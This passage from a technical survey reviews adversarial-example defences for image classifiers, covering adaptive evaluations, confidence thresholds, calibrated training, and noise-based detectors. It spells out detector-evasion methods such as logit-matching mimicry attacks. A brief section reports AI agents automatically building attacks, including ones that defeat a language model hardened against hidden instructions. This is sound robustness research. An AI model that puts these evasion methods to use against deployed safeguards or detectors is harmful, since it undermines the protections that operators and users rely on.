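The choice of dataset misled researchers too. On MNIST, attacked digits differed clearly from clean ones in their last principal components, the patterns that vary least between clean images. The difference came from the blank border around each digit, where clean pixels are almost always exactly zero and attacks had left faint marks. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared on them.

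### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack, one designed against that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether this had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to cover different ideas, not because they seemed weak. Several were detectors, including the noise-based one that Hosseini and colleagues had evaded.

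Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences and reduced accuracy well below the published figures. For most of the defences, accuracy fell to that of a network without the defence. All but one of the teams behind the defences replied and agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the ideas behind the defences might add some robustness in a different version, but nobody had yet shown that they did.

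The new attacks used only known methods and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common fault was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was using a loss that doesn't measure the attack's success, so even a perfect search could fail. Ordinary PGD has this fault when the defence is a confidence threshold, because it does not favour any one wrong class. Against many detectors, Tramèr and colleagues recommend choosing a clean image of another class and searching for a small change that gives the attacked image the same inner-layer values as the clean one. A detector that uses those values then has little basis for telling the two images apart.

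Defences combined with adversarial training were often less robust than adversarial training alone, although many papers claimed that the combination made their defence stronger. This happened because the attack used in training was too weak to find the adversarial examples.

### Signs that a test was too weak

Some results are impossible, or very unlikely, if an attack is working properly. Testers can look for them without knowing a better attack.

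- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack. The many-step attacker could take the same single step and stop, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats this as evidence of an error in the attack, such as steps that are too large.
- Success falls as the radius grows. Every change allowed at a small radius is also allowed at a larger one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the change. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, point out that the attacker may then submit an image of any class, so the search must be stuck. This also holds with a detector, since a useful one has to accept most genuine images of the other classes.
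- Query-only attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail. A white-box attacker could run the same queries, and *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this pattern a strong indication of obfuscated gradients.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), the gradient attack then needs improving.
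- The gradient is zero, or the loss changes by 10% or more when the tester adds a tiny amount of noise. In either case the gradient gives the search no reliable direction.
- The loss is still falling when the attack stops. More steps would probably have done more damage. Pintor and colleagues note that two papers had tested their defences with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD.
- The search passed through a successful input but returned a later, unsuccessful one. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.
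- The attack fools a copy of the system without the detector but not the full system. The test then measures how well the attack transfers, not how well the detector resists an attacker who knows about it.

Researchers sometimes dispute these signs. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting one line of code broke Sabre, a defence that cleans images before classifying them, and lists several such checks that the original evaluation had failed. Sabre's developers replied that many-step attacks beat one-step attacks only if they stop changing an image once it is misclassified, and that random noise was irrelevant because they had claimed robustness only to gradient-based attacks. Neither reply justifies the evaluation. An attacker can keep the first success and ignore later steps. If random noise does more damage than a gradient attack of the same size,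 the gradient attack isn't working, whatever kind of robustness the developers claimed.

A test without any of these signs may still be too weak. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but can't show that no bugs remain. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises papers that treat a list of five common signs as conclusive. It argues that defences which add noise inside the network can obfuscate gradients without showing the usual signs.

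The same weakness has reappeared in defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) and *AutoDojo* (2026) found that fixed attacks made many defences look stronger than they were. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, think the problem is getting worse, because success is harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier.

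### Attacks built by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own analysis. AI agents have since begun to do some of this work. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents the code of published image defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. The benchmark has 51 defences from research code and 24 that teachers rewrote as exercises.

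| Agent | Exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

A defence counts as broken when an attack cuts its accuracy to less than half of what it is on clean images, so a drop from 90% to 50% doesn't count. Attacks on some of the defences were already published, and the models may have seen them in training. But in a preprint of the same work, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that giving an agent the earlier attack paper didn't help much.

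The preprint also recorded where the agents failed. The best agent at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. Many failures were therefore ordinary software problems, and a defence that survived such a test may not be robust.

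These results come from 2025 models and probably understate what agents can do now. In *Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (2025), attacks designed by a language model consistently beat hand-made ones on image classifiers that learn new classes from a few examples. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new attacks that succeeded 100% of the time against a language model hardened against hidden instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. *Claudini* proposes such automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defence. Automated attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the 2025 preprint, which most developers could afford.

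## Experiments on rejecting low-confidence inputs

A confidence threshold needs no extra network, and the separation theorem gives some reason to expect it to work on adversarially trained classifiers. Wu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with attacks that maximise confidence. The threshold worked at small perturbation radii, though it also rejected many clean images, and it mostly failed near the radius used in training.

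### Thresholds on an adversarially trained network

The test used the robust network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at a radius of about 0.03, and 1,000 test images that it classified correctly. For each image, Wu and colleagues ran PGD targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with 10 random starts and 100 steps, and kept the most confident wrong answer.

| Radius | Threshold | Wrong answers without rejection | Wrong answers accepted | Clean images accepted |
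|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 90% | 11% | 2.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.010 | 99% | 11% | 0% | 72.6% |
| 0.020 | 90% | 21.7% | 14.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.020 | 99% | 21.7% | 3.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.030 | 90% | 34.7% | 29.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.030 | 99% | 34.7% | 16.0% | 76.5% |

On an ordinarily trained network, the threshold rejected almost none of the attacked images. Even at a radius of 0.010, the attack made the network misclassify 99.3% of images, and 98.9% still passed a 99% confidence threshold. Adversarial training therefore makes confidence more informative, as the theory predicts.

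However, even the lowest threshold in the table rejects at least 10% of the clean images that the network would have classified correctly, ten times the rate that Carlini and Wagner considered too high for most uses. Robust accuracy with detection counts those rejections as failures. At a radius of 0.010, the 99% threshold gives what looks like the best result in the table because it rejects every wrong answer, but by this measure the defence succeeds on only 72.6% of these images, compared with 89% without a threshold. The 90% threshold succeeds on at most 86.7%.

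At 0.030, a 99% threshold may help. The network succeeds on 65.3% of the images without a threshold and on between 60.5% and 76.5% with it, depending on how many of the rejected clean images the attacker could have exploited anyway. The overlap is probably large, since rejected images and exploitable images both tend to lie near a decision boundary.

### Why two tests at the training radius disagree

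In their separation test at the same radius, Wu and colleagues had found 90%-confident wrong answers for 26 of 300 random images (8.7%) on this network, whereas the table gives 29.7%.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the 8.7% figure is about 1.6 percentage points with 300 images. The choice of images doesn't explain it either. The 300 were a random sample, which would include some that the network misclassified even before the attack. Those should be easier to turn into confident errors, so the first test should have found more confident errors, not fewer.

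The remaining difference between the two tests is the attack. The first test used a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's method, and the second used a strengthened PGD that tried every wrong class from many starting points. The higher figure is the better estimate, but it may still be too low. The second attack found wrong answers of any confidence for about 43% of all images, including those the network misclassified without an attack. Mądry and colleagues had reported 54% for the same network, using a 20-step attack at a slightly larger radius.

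Wu and colleagues offered two explanations for the loss of control near 0.03. Gradient descent may be unable to search such a large region properly during training, or the goal may be unreasonable, since a region that large also contains images with so much random noise that high confidence is not justified. They suggested requiring confident, correct answers only within a small distance, such as 0.01, and low confidence beyond it.

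### Training a network to be unsure

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which Stutz and colleagues published in 2020, is close to that suggestion. It teaches the network to become less confident as the input moves away from the clean image, so that a threshold can reject the attack. Half of each training batch is clean. For the other half, training goes as follows:

1. Search within the radius ε for the change δ that gives any wrong class the highest probability.
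2. Compute a weight from the size of the change, λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ, with ρ = 10. This is the "power transition".
3. Train the network to output λ times the correct label plus (1 − λ) times an equal split between all K classes.

With ten classes, the target confidence in the correct label falls very quickly:

| Size of change, as a share of ε | λ | Target for the correct class |
|---|---|---|
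| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 91% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.35 | 41% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 10% |

Training doesn't include changes larger than ε, but a network that has learned to make low-confidence predictions at the edge of this range may well do the same beyond it.

The defender then sets the confidence threshold so that it rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the threshold was about 60%. Stutz and colleagues chose it using only clean images, so it doesn't depend on which attacks they expected.

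The main attack was PGD with the same objective as in step 1. It took a step only if the step raised the wrong class's probability, and otherwise reduced the step size. Starting one run from the clean image instead of a random point was useful. The attack needed only 200 steps against ordinary adversarial training, but up to 1,000 against CCAT.

The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-10 with the 1% rule. Both networks were trained on half clean and half attacked images, using only ℓ∞ attacks at a radius of 0.03. The error rate is the number of wrong answers that pass the threshold, divided by the number of images for which at least one allowed version passes.

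| Attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (seen in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1 (sum of all changes), 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| ℓ0, 10 pixels | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 78.7% | 66.1% |

CCAT was therefore slightly worse than the adversarially trained network on the attack CCAT had trained on, and apparently much better on most others. Its error on clean inputs before rejection was also lower, at 10.1% compared with 16.6%. When the attacker started from random noise instead of a photograph, CCAT rejected all the resulting inputs, while the adversarially trained network accepted 75% of them.

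The ℓ2 figure must be too low, however. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each changes by at most 0.03, the total ℓ2 change is at most 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.66. An attacker who is allowed an ℓ2 change of 2 can therefore use every successful image from the first row of the table. Those make up 68.4% of the eligible images. At least 89% of all images pass the threshold when clean, so the true ℓ2 error must be at least 61%. The ℓ2 attacks produced an error of only 52.2%, so they were too weak. The same contradiction appears on SVHN, where CCAT's error was 39.1% for the seen attack and 29.0% for the ℓ2 attack. CCAT may still be better than adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks, but by less than the table suggests.

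### Later tests of calibrated training

On SVHN, CCAT's error was 23.6% under the best single attack run and only 13.7% under the second-best, but its worst-case error across all runs was 39.1%. For adversarial training, the best run reached 52.1% and all runs together 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took this as a sign that CCAT is harder to break. But CCAT's large gap was already a warning, because it would also be expected if most searches got stuck. CCAT makes the network's output nearly flat over most of the region around an image, so the gradient gives an attack little direction there. That would also explain why attacks worked best when they started from the clean image, where the confidence still changes steeply.

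Later tests support the less favorable interpretation. Pang and colleagues measured accuracy on accepted inputs, using a threshold that rejects at most 5% of correctly classified inputs. CCAT's accuracy was 51.7% under 100-step PGD, but 34.2% when the attack targeted each wrong class separately. Between the same two attacks, the accuracy of their own method, used with an ordinary adversarially trained network, fell only from 58.2% to 56.2%.

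Chen and colleagues designed a stronger attack on confidence thresholds. It maximises the logarithm of each wrong class's probability in turn, tries three step sizes, and keeps the most damaging result. Against the original attack, CCAT's robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 was 43.7% at a radius of 8/255 and 38.2% at 16/255. Against the stronger attacks, it was 27.7% and 8.8%. Plain adversarial training with a confidence threshold had 50.0% and 10.5%, so CCAT no longer had an advantage even at the larger radius. Chen and colleagues tested only ℓ∞ attacks. A change of 8/255 to every colour value has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, so an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 2 could do at least as much damage to the CCAT network as the ℓ∞ attack at 8/255.

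CCAT also rejects images that have not been attacked. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that CCAT rejects a large share of images with small amounts of random noise added. The paper proposes passing every image that CCAT rejects to a second, randomised classifier, which may accept the image.

### The cost of rejecting slightly altered images

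Chen and colleagues argue that rejecting altered images should be penalized, giving the example of a self-driving car that needs a person to step in because it can't read a slightly altered speed-limit sign. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.4, CCAT rejected 1.8% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected at least one version that differed by no more than 0.02. This follows from the training target, in which confidence has already fallen to 55% at a change of 0.02, about 7% of the 0.3 maximum used in training.

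Earlier work had used a fixed penalty for rejection. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) trained a classifier together with a separate function that decides when to reject, with a penalty of 1 for an error and a constant c for a rejection. With two classes, c has to be below 1/2, because the penalty for guessing is no more than 1/2 on average. If c is zero, rejecting everything minimizes the penalty. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) found that in linear classifiers, as expected, a higher penalty for rejection led to fewer rejections and more errors. When training covered large perturbations, the two classes overlapped so much that the classifier rejected almost everything.

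Chen and colleagues instead use a rejection loss that decreases as the size r of the change grows. One version is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, where ε is the attack radius. With t = 2, the loss for rejecting an image is 0.81 if it was changed by a tenth of the radius and 0.25 if it was changed by half. Another version sets the loss to 1 up to a fraction α₀ of the radius and to 0 beyond it. The attacker chooses whichever outcome gives the higher loss, a wrong answer or a rejection, and the total robust loss is the average over all images. If α₀ = 0, the total robust loss equals one minus robust accuracy with detection.

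They also proposed rejecting inputs based on consistency instead of confidence. The defender runs ten PGD steps within a small distance of the input and rejects it if the label changes. On CIFAR-10, they set the distance to 0.0055 (1.4/255) to reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images. This is Tramèr's method for turning a classifier into a detector, with a smaller search radius.

A theorem, stated for two classes and an exact search, shows what to expect. Suppose the defender searches within δε, and the measure counts rejections within αε of the clean image as failures. Then the error at radius ε is at most the original classifier's error without rejection at radius

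ε′ = max( (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε )

With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, this is Tramèr's halving of the radius. For a search radius of 1.4/255 and attacks of up to 8/255, ε′ is 6.6/255 if α is at most about 0.65. The defender should therefore expect a modest gain, as if the attack were about one-sixth smaller, without having to reject images that have barely changed.

The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10, where lower is better. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

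| Defence | 8/255, α₀ = 0 | 8/255, α₀ = 0.05 | 8/255, t = 2 | 16/255, α₀ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.912 |
| Adversarial training, consistency check | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.829 |
| TRADES, consistency check | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.781 |

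CCAT's loss of 1.000 means that for every test image, the attacker could either force an error or, by changing each pixel by at most 0.4/255, force a rejection. This change is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

The consistency check gains about 7 percentage points over a confidence threshold at 8/255, consistent with the theorem. Chen and colleagues attacked the check by looking for inputs that the network assigns to the same wrong class before and after the defender's search. They used BPDA because the search has no usable gradient. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 57.4% under this adaptive attack and 57.5% under an attack that only maximised confidence. It is hard for a short search to move an image out of a wrong class's region when the image is deep inside it. Robust accuracy was 60.7% under AutoAttack, which ignores the rejection step. The gap between AutoAttack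 and the adaptive attack was larger on SVHN, where robust accuracy was 64.2% and 56.7% respectively.

The check requires ten extra forward and backward passes for each input, and it doesn't suit a defender who can't accept any rejections. On handwritten digits, the TRADES network with the check had a robust accuracy of 95.8% when rejections of altered images counted as successes, but only 0.4% when they counted as failures, because an attacker who used the full radius could get almost any digit rejected.

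### Learned rejection scores

Pang and colleagues' rectified confidence is a corrected score that estimates the probability of the correct label. They report that its guarantee covered only about half of the attacked images in their test, and a defender can't tell which half without knowing the correct labels.

In practice, the corrected score raised accuracy on accepted inputs only slightly for attacked CIFAR-10 images, from 57.2% to 58.4%. Knowing the correct label's true probability would have raised it by 31 percentage points.

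Other learned scores did worse than plain confidence. Under 100-step PGD at 8/255, a version of Kato and colleagues' rejection function gave 36.0% accuracy on accepted inputs, compared with 57.3% for an adversarially trained network with a simple confidence threshold. Five other scores based on the network's internal values gave 52.7% to 54.9%.

Pang and colleagues tested their own method against five adaptive attacks, each with 500 steps and 10 restarts, and report that it still did better than the alternatives. They also found that the smallest ℓ∞ change that fools both the classifier and the corrected score was 2.6 times as large as the smallest change that fools the classifier alone. But they required the attacked image to score higher than half of the training images, which no real service would demand. A detector based on the size of the network's logits did almost as well in the same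 test, at 2.55 times.

When Chen and colleagues attacked the corrected score directly, it lost its advantage over a plain confidence threshold. At 8/255, its robust accuracy with detection was 48.8%, compared with 50.0% for the threshold. At 16/255, the figures were 11.3% and 10.5%.

### Results from 2026

All these experiments used networks that are several years old. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 73.7% at 8/255 without rejecting anything, compared with 57.1% for the best defence in the table above. Chen and colleagues used a small network, so the difference doesn't show that rejection is useless, but a defender would gain more from a better classifier than from any rejection rule tested so far.

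A more accurate classifier can have less useful confidence scores. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with six existing methods under the same conditions, using four kinds of image augmentation and three random seeds. A 2024 method called IKL-AT was more accurate than plain adversarial training, averaging 69.9% over clean and attacked images compared with 68.1%, but it was slightly worse at assigning higher uncertainty to its errors than to its correct answers.

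Another experiment measured the share of attacked images each network could answer with at most 5% of its accepted answers wrong. For three strong methods, the shares were 26%, 23% and 18%. With perfect uncertainty scores, the same networks could have answered more than half. A real defender would do worse than these measured results, because finding the right threshold for this test requires knowing the attack in advance.

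Evidential adversarial training has the network output an amount of evidence for each class instead of ordinary logits. Adding 1 to each amount gives the values α₁ to α_K, and the probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all the α values. During training, the attack searches for the input that most changes the logarithms of these values, and the network learns to keep them stable. The defender rejects inputs whose class probabilities are too evenly spread. Averaged over clean and attacked images, accuracy rose from 70.3% for the best earlier method to 71.8%. The main measure of undetected errors is the share of inputs that are both misclassified and accepted, averaged over all acceptance rates. It fell from 7.7% to 6.5%.

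The main tests used AutoAttack and PGD, neither of which tries to make the network certain of its wrong answer. The reported figures suggest that this matters a great deal, because one group of adversarially trained networks made errors that were easier to detect under attack than on clean images. For a network with error rate e, the undetected-error measure would be e²/2 with perfect uncertainty scores and e/2 with random ones. These networks had an error rate of 48.4% under AutoAttack, so the measure could range from 11.7% to 24.2%. It was 12.3%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97 for telling wrong answers from right ones. The same calculation gives an AUC of about 0.87 on clean images.

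This odd result is probably due to how AutoAttack works. Pang and colleagues point out that it returns the clean image whenever it fails to change the label, so correct predictions keep their normal high confidence. Their own method was 84.3% accurate on accepted inputs under AutoAttack and 56.2% accurate under the attack that targeted each wrong class. For plain adversarial training under 100-step PGD, they measured an AUC of 0.77.

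*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) argues that showing a detector works requires testing it against an adaptive attack as well as a standard one. For evidential training, an adaptive attack would maximise the evidence for one wrong class at a time, as Chen and colleagues did with confidence. Until someone has run such an attack, the improvement from 7.7% to 6.5% is better evidence of how the method handles accidental uncertainty than of how it handles an attacker who aims for certainty.

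## Experiments on detectors that look for traces of an attack

A confidence threshold uses a number that the classifier already produces, but many other detectors look for side effects of an attack, such as unusual values in the network's inner layers or an answer that changes too easily when the defender adds noise. These detectors often catch nearly every standard attack. Hosseini and colleagues evaded a noise-based detector and then tried to repair it.

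### The log-odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built on the fact that an attacked image stays very close to its original. On CIFAR-10, the distance between them was about 7.5% of the distance from the attacked image to the nearest other image. Because the attacker tunes the perturbation to exact pixel values, they expected that changing those values with random noise would push the network's prediction back towards the original class. In their tests, noise raised the original class's probability but generally didn't make it the highest. They therefore used noise to measure which way the prediction shifts rather than to restore the label directly.

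Let y be the label that the network predicts and z any other class. The log-odds of z against y are Z_z(x) − Z_y(x), which is negative because y has the highest logit. Adding noise η changes the log-odds by

g_yz(x, η) = [Z_z(x + η) − Z_y(x + η)] − [Z_z(x) − Z_y(x)]

The network confuses some pairs of classes easily, so noise moves their log-odds a lot even on clean images. To allow for this, the defender subtracts the average change for that pair on clean training images and divides by the standard deviation. The average of the result over many draws of noise is the test statistic, ḡ_yz(x). The defender flags the input if

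max over z ≠ y of [ ḡ_yz(x) − τ_yz ] ≥ 0

where τ_yz is a threshold for each pair of classes. Roth and colleagues set the thresholds on held-out images to catch as many attacks as possible while flagging under 1% of clean images. To correct the label of a flagged input, the defender returns the class z with the highest value of ḡ_yz(x) − τ_yz.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker has altered a truck so that the network answers "frog", and both thresholds are 2.

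| Other class | Log-odds without noise | Log-odds with noise | Change | Change on clean frogs (mean, standard deviation) | ḡ | ḡ − τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | −5 | −2 | +3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | +3 |
| Cat | −8 | −4 | +4 | 2, 2 | 1 | −1 |

The log-odds of "cat" rise more than those of "truck", but a rise of that size is common on clean frog images. The rise for "truck" is far outside the normal range, so the defender flags the image and changes the label to "truck".

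On a wide ResNet, a common type of image network, the test flagged 99.1% of CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at 8/255 and 0.2% of clean ones. On smaller networks, it flagged 94% to 95% of attacked images and up to 1.4% of clean ones. Roth and colleagues also reported that, after correction, accuracy was 92.7% on the attacked images, compared with 2.6% without the defence, and 96.0% on clean images. The corrected results come from a refined correction step, in which a small classifier trained on PGD attacks picks the label from the nine scores.

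An adversarially trained network of the same design had 55.2% accuracy under attack and 87.3% on clean images. The noise test seemed far better on both measures, which was itself a reason to doubt it. A defence that returns the correct label for 92.7% of attacked images is itself a robust classifier, so it can be compared with others at the full radius, without Tramèr's halving. Seven years later, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was still 19 percentage points below that 92.7%.

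Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and ran PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier would still give the wrong label when noise was added. Detection fell to 71.4% with 4.5% false positives, and accuracy after correction fell to 56.0%. They considered these figures remarkably high for such an attack.

### An attack can be too confident

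Tramèr and colleagues explained why this attack was too weak. Before standardisation, the change in the log-odds is the sum of two parts:

[Z_z(x + η) − Z_y(x + η)] + [Z_y(x) − Z_z(x)]

The first part is high if the network favors class z after the defender adds noise. The second part is the predicted class's lead without noise. An attacked image passes the test only if the sum of the two parts is no higher than it is for an ordinary image.

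Attacks that stop at the decision boundary produce a small lead, but noise easily changes the answer, so the first part is high. PGD keeps widening the lead, so the second part is abnormally high. Averaging PGD over noisy copies lowers the first part but still leaves the lead too large. Against this detector, the attacker therefore wants the confidence and stability under noise that a clean image of the wrong class would have, rather than the highest possible confidence in that class.

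The mimicry attack of Hosseini and colleagues aims for exactly that. For each class t, the attacker first averages the logits of clean images that the network assigns to t. The result is one profile without noise, h_t, and one with noise, h′_t. The attacker then searches within the radius for an image x′ that minimises

0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − h_t‖₂ + 0.75 · ‖Z(x′ + η) − h′_t‖₂

In the example, the altered truck would produce the logits of a typical frog, and noise would move them by the typical amount. Both standardised scores would then be near 0, well below the threshold of 2.

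Hosseini and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-56, using 50 PGD steps at a radius of 8/255. They also built a stronger version of the defence, a small neural network that receives the ten logits without noise and the ten average logits with noise. The table gives the share of attacked images that each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate, at four noise levels.

| Attack | Log-odds test | Trained detector |
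|---|---|---|
| High-confidence attack that ignores the detector | 55.4% to 99.9% | 99.0% to 100% |
| The same attack, averaged over noisy copies | 48.8% to 88.2% | 81.6% to 99.6% |
| Mimicry | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 1.6% |

A detector that flagged 5% of all images at random would have caught more mimicry attacks than either of these detectors. The attack also defeats the correction step, because the defender changes a label only after flagging the image.

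Tramèr and colleagues got the same result on the original wide ResNet, using the code that Roth and colleagues released. Their attack matched the logits of a single clean image from another class instead of a class average. Even when the attack ignored the noise, it fooled the classifier every time, and the defence caught only 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. More sources made detection worse because the defender had to loosen each test to keep the overall false-positive rate fixed. When the attack also averaged the matching loss over noisy copies, the defence caught none.

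Both groups attacked classifiers with standard training. Small changes to an image can't easily make an adversarially trained network reproduce the logits of another class, so Tramèr and colleagues thought their attack would probably fail on such a network. They left open how well the noise test would work on one and whether a better attack exists.

### Retraining the detector 25 times

Hosseini and colleagues found that training a detector on the attack that beat it didn't protect it from an adapted version of that attack. After training on mimicry images, their detector caught 62.7% of new ones at a 5% false positive rate. When they added the detector's loss to the attack, detection fell to 1.7%.

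Next they repeated the cycle 25 times, each time attacking the current detector and then training it on 1,000 of the resulting images and 1,000 clean ones. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry attacks but only 2.9% of new attacks aimed at it.

Hosseini and colleagues concluded that the trace was not tied to how classification works. A network can label photographs well whether or not its logits respond to noise in a particular way, so ordinary training does nothing to stop an attacker from changing that response. The detector receives only 20 numbers, while the attacker can adjust all 3,072 colour values of the image. If an altered truck produces the same 20 numbers as a clean frog, no detector using only those numbers can tell them apart. The experiment doesn't prove that such a match exists for every image, and 2,000 images per round is a small training set. But the detection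 rate had barely changed after 25 rounds, which suggests that more of the same training would not have helped much.

Combining two traces doesn't necessarily help either, even if avoiding one seems to make the other harder to avoid. A 2019 detector by Hu and colleagues rejected an input if noise changed the class probabilities too much, or if a fresh attack needed too many steps to change the input's label. The first check catches attacks that stop at the decision boundary, and the second catches those that go far beyond it. Tramèr and colleagues started with a high-confidence adversarial example and searched the straight line between it and the original image. They moved towards the original if the example was too far from the boundary, and away from it if the example was too sensitive to noise. This search needed no gradients from the detector, but it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% with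 no attacks detected.

### Detectors that have to know the correct class

Detectors do better if they have to recognise what is in the image. Yin and colleagues (2020) trained a separate detector for each class to accept clean images of that class and reject images of other classes, including attacked ones. Tramèr and colleagues, who had at first expected this defence to withstand their attacks, cut its robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another, at a 5% false-positive rate and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Using more steps and 10 restarts lowered these figures by only one more percentage point. The defence was weaker than ordinary adversarial training but held up much better than the noise test.

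In a similar experiment from November 2026, *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far left the original classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it as a "verifier". The classifier chooses the label, and the defender rejects the input if the verifier gives that label too low a probability. Each class has its own threshold, which rejects about 5% of clean images.

Each step of the verifier's training begins with an attack on both networks. Within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the attack searches for an image that makes the classifier predict a chosen wrong class and the verifier give the correct class a low probability. It also tries to reproduce the wrong class's "signature", a set of up to 256 inner-layer values that best separate genuine images of that class from attacked ones. The verifier is then trained to label the attacked image correctly while keeping its outputs on clean images close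 to the original classifier's. The defender does not need the signatures after training.

The main measure is the bypass rate, the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the detector accepts. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the full method had a bypass rate of 53.8%, compared with 99.8% without training on these attacks. A second network is therefore almost useless as a check unless it is trained against an attacker who targets both networks.

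The signatures didn't improve detection. Averaged over three runs, the bypass rate was 57.2% with them and 51.1% without. They did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

| Detector on CIFAR-10, each attacked directly | Bypass rate |
|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% |
| Classifier on inner-layer values | 98.0% |
| Energy score, computed from all the logits | 99.3% |
| Confidence threshold | 99.4% |
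| Distance from typical inner-layer values | 100% |

### Why adaptive training helped in 2026 but not in 2019

The detector of Hosseini and colleagues used only 20 numbers to classify an image as clean or tampered with. The 2026 verifier takes the whole image as input and is trained to classify what it shows. To evade it, an attacker has to make an adversarially trained network classify a truck as a frog, which is much harder than reproducing a frog's logits in an ordinary network. The verifier also had far more training data, about 25,000 CIFAR-10 images in each of 20 passes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

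The verifier is essentially a robust classifier and, as expected, its success rate is similar to that of one. The attacks fooled the original classifier on at least 96.4% of the images, so at a bypass rate of 57.2% the whole attack succeeded on at least 55% of them. The classifier labels about 93% of clean images correctly, so robust accuracy with detection is at most about 42%. On clean images, the defence gives and accepts a correct answer at least 87% of the time. In 2017, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues did about as well without a detector, with 45.8% robust accuracy and 87.3% clean accuracy. That network was larger and trained on all the data, but the comparison provides no evidence that splitting the work between two networks avoids the usual trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

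The verifier alone classified 85.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the original classifier on the same images. The original classifier still assigns the labels, so the verifier's lower accuracy doesn't directly change them, but it does cause some clean images to be rejected. At a stricter threshold with 1% false positives, the detector caught only 21.5% of the attacks.

The ℓ∞ tests used PGD and two stronger variants that were not part of training. The bypass rates of all three were within half a percentage point of one another, which makes it less likely that the search simply failed. But each attack targeted one preset wrong class. Attackers who can try all nine usually do better, as they did against confidence thresholds, so the true bypass rate is probably higher.

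Under an attack with an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, the bypass rate rose to 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe this as a limit on robustness across types of perturbation, but the size of the perturbation may matter just as much. Images in both datasets are 32 × 32 pixels, so this radius covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 and many larger ones. The third dataset, STL-10, has photographs of 96 × 96 pixels, for which the same ℓ∞ limit allows an ℓ2 change of up to 5.2. A radius of 3.0 is therefore fairly tight on STL-10, and the ℓ2 bypass rate there was 37.6%, lower than the 51.3% for PGD under the ℓ∞ limit.

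### A detector whose results look too good

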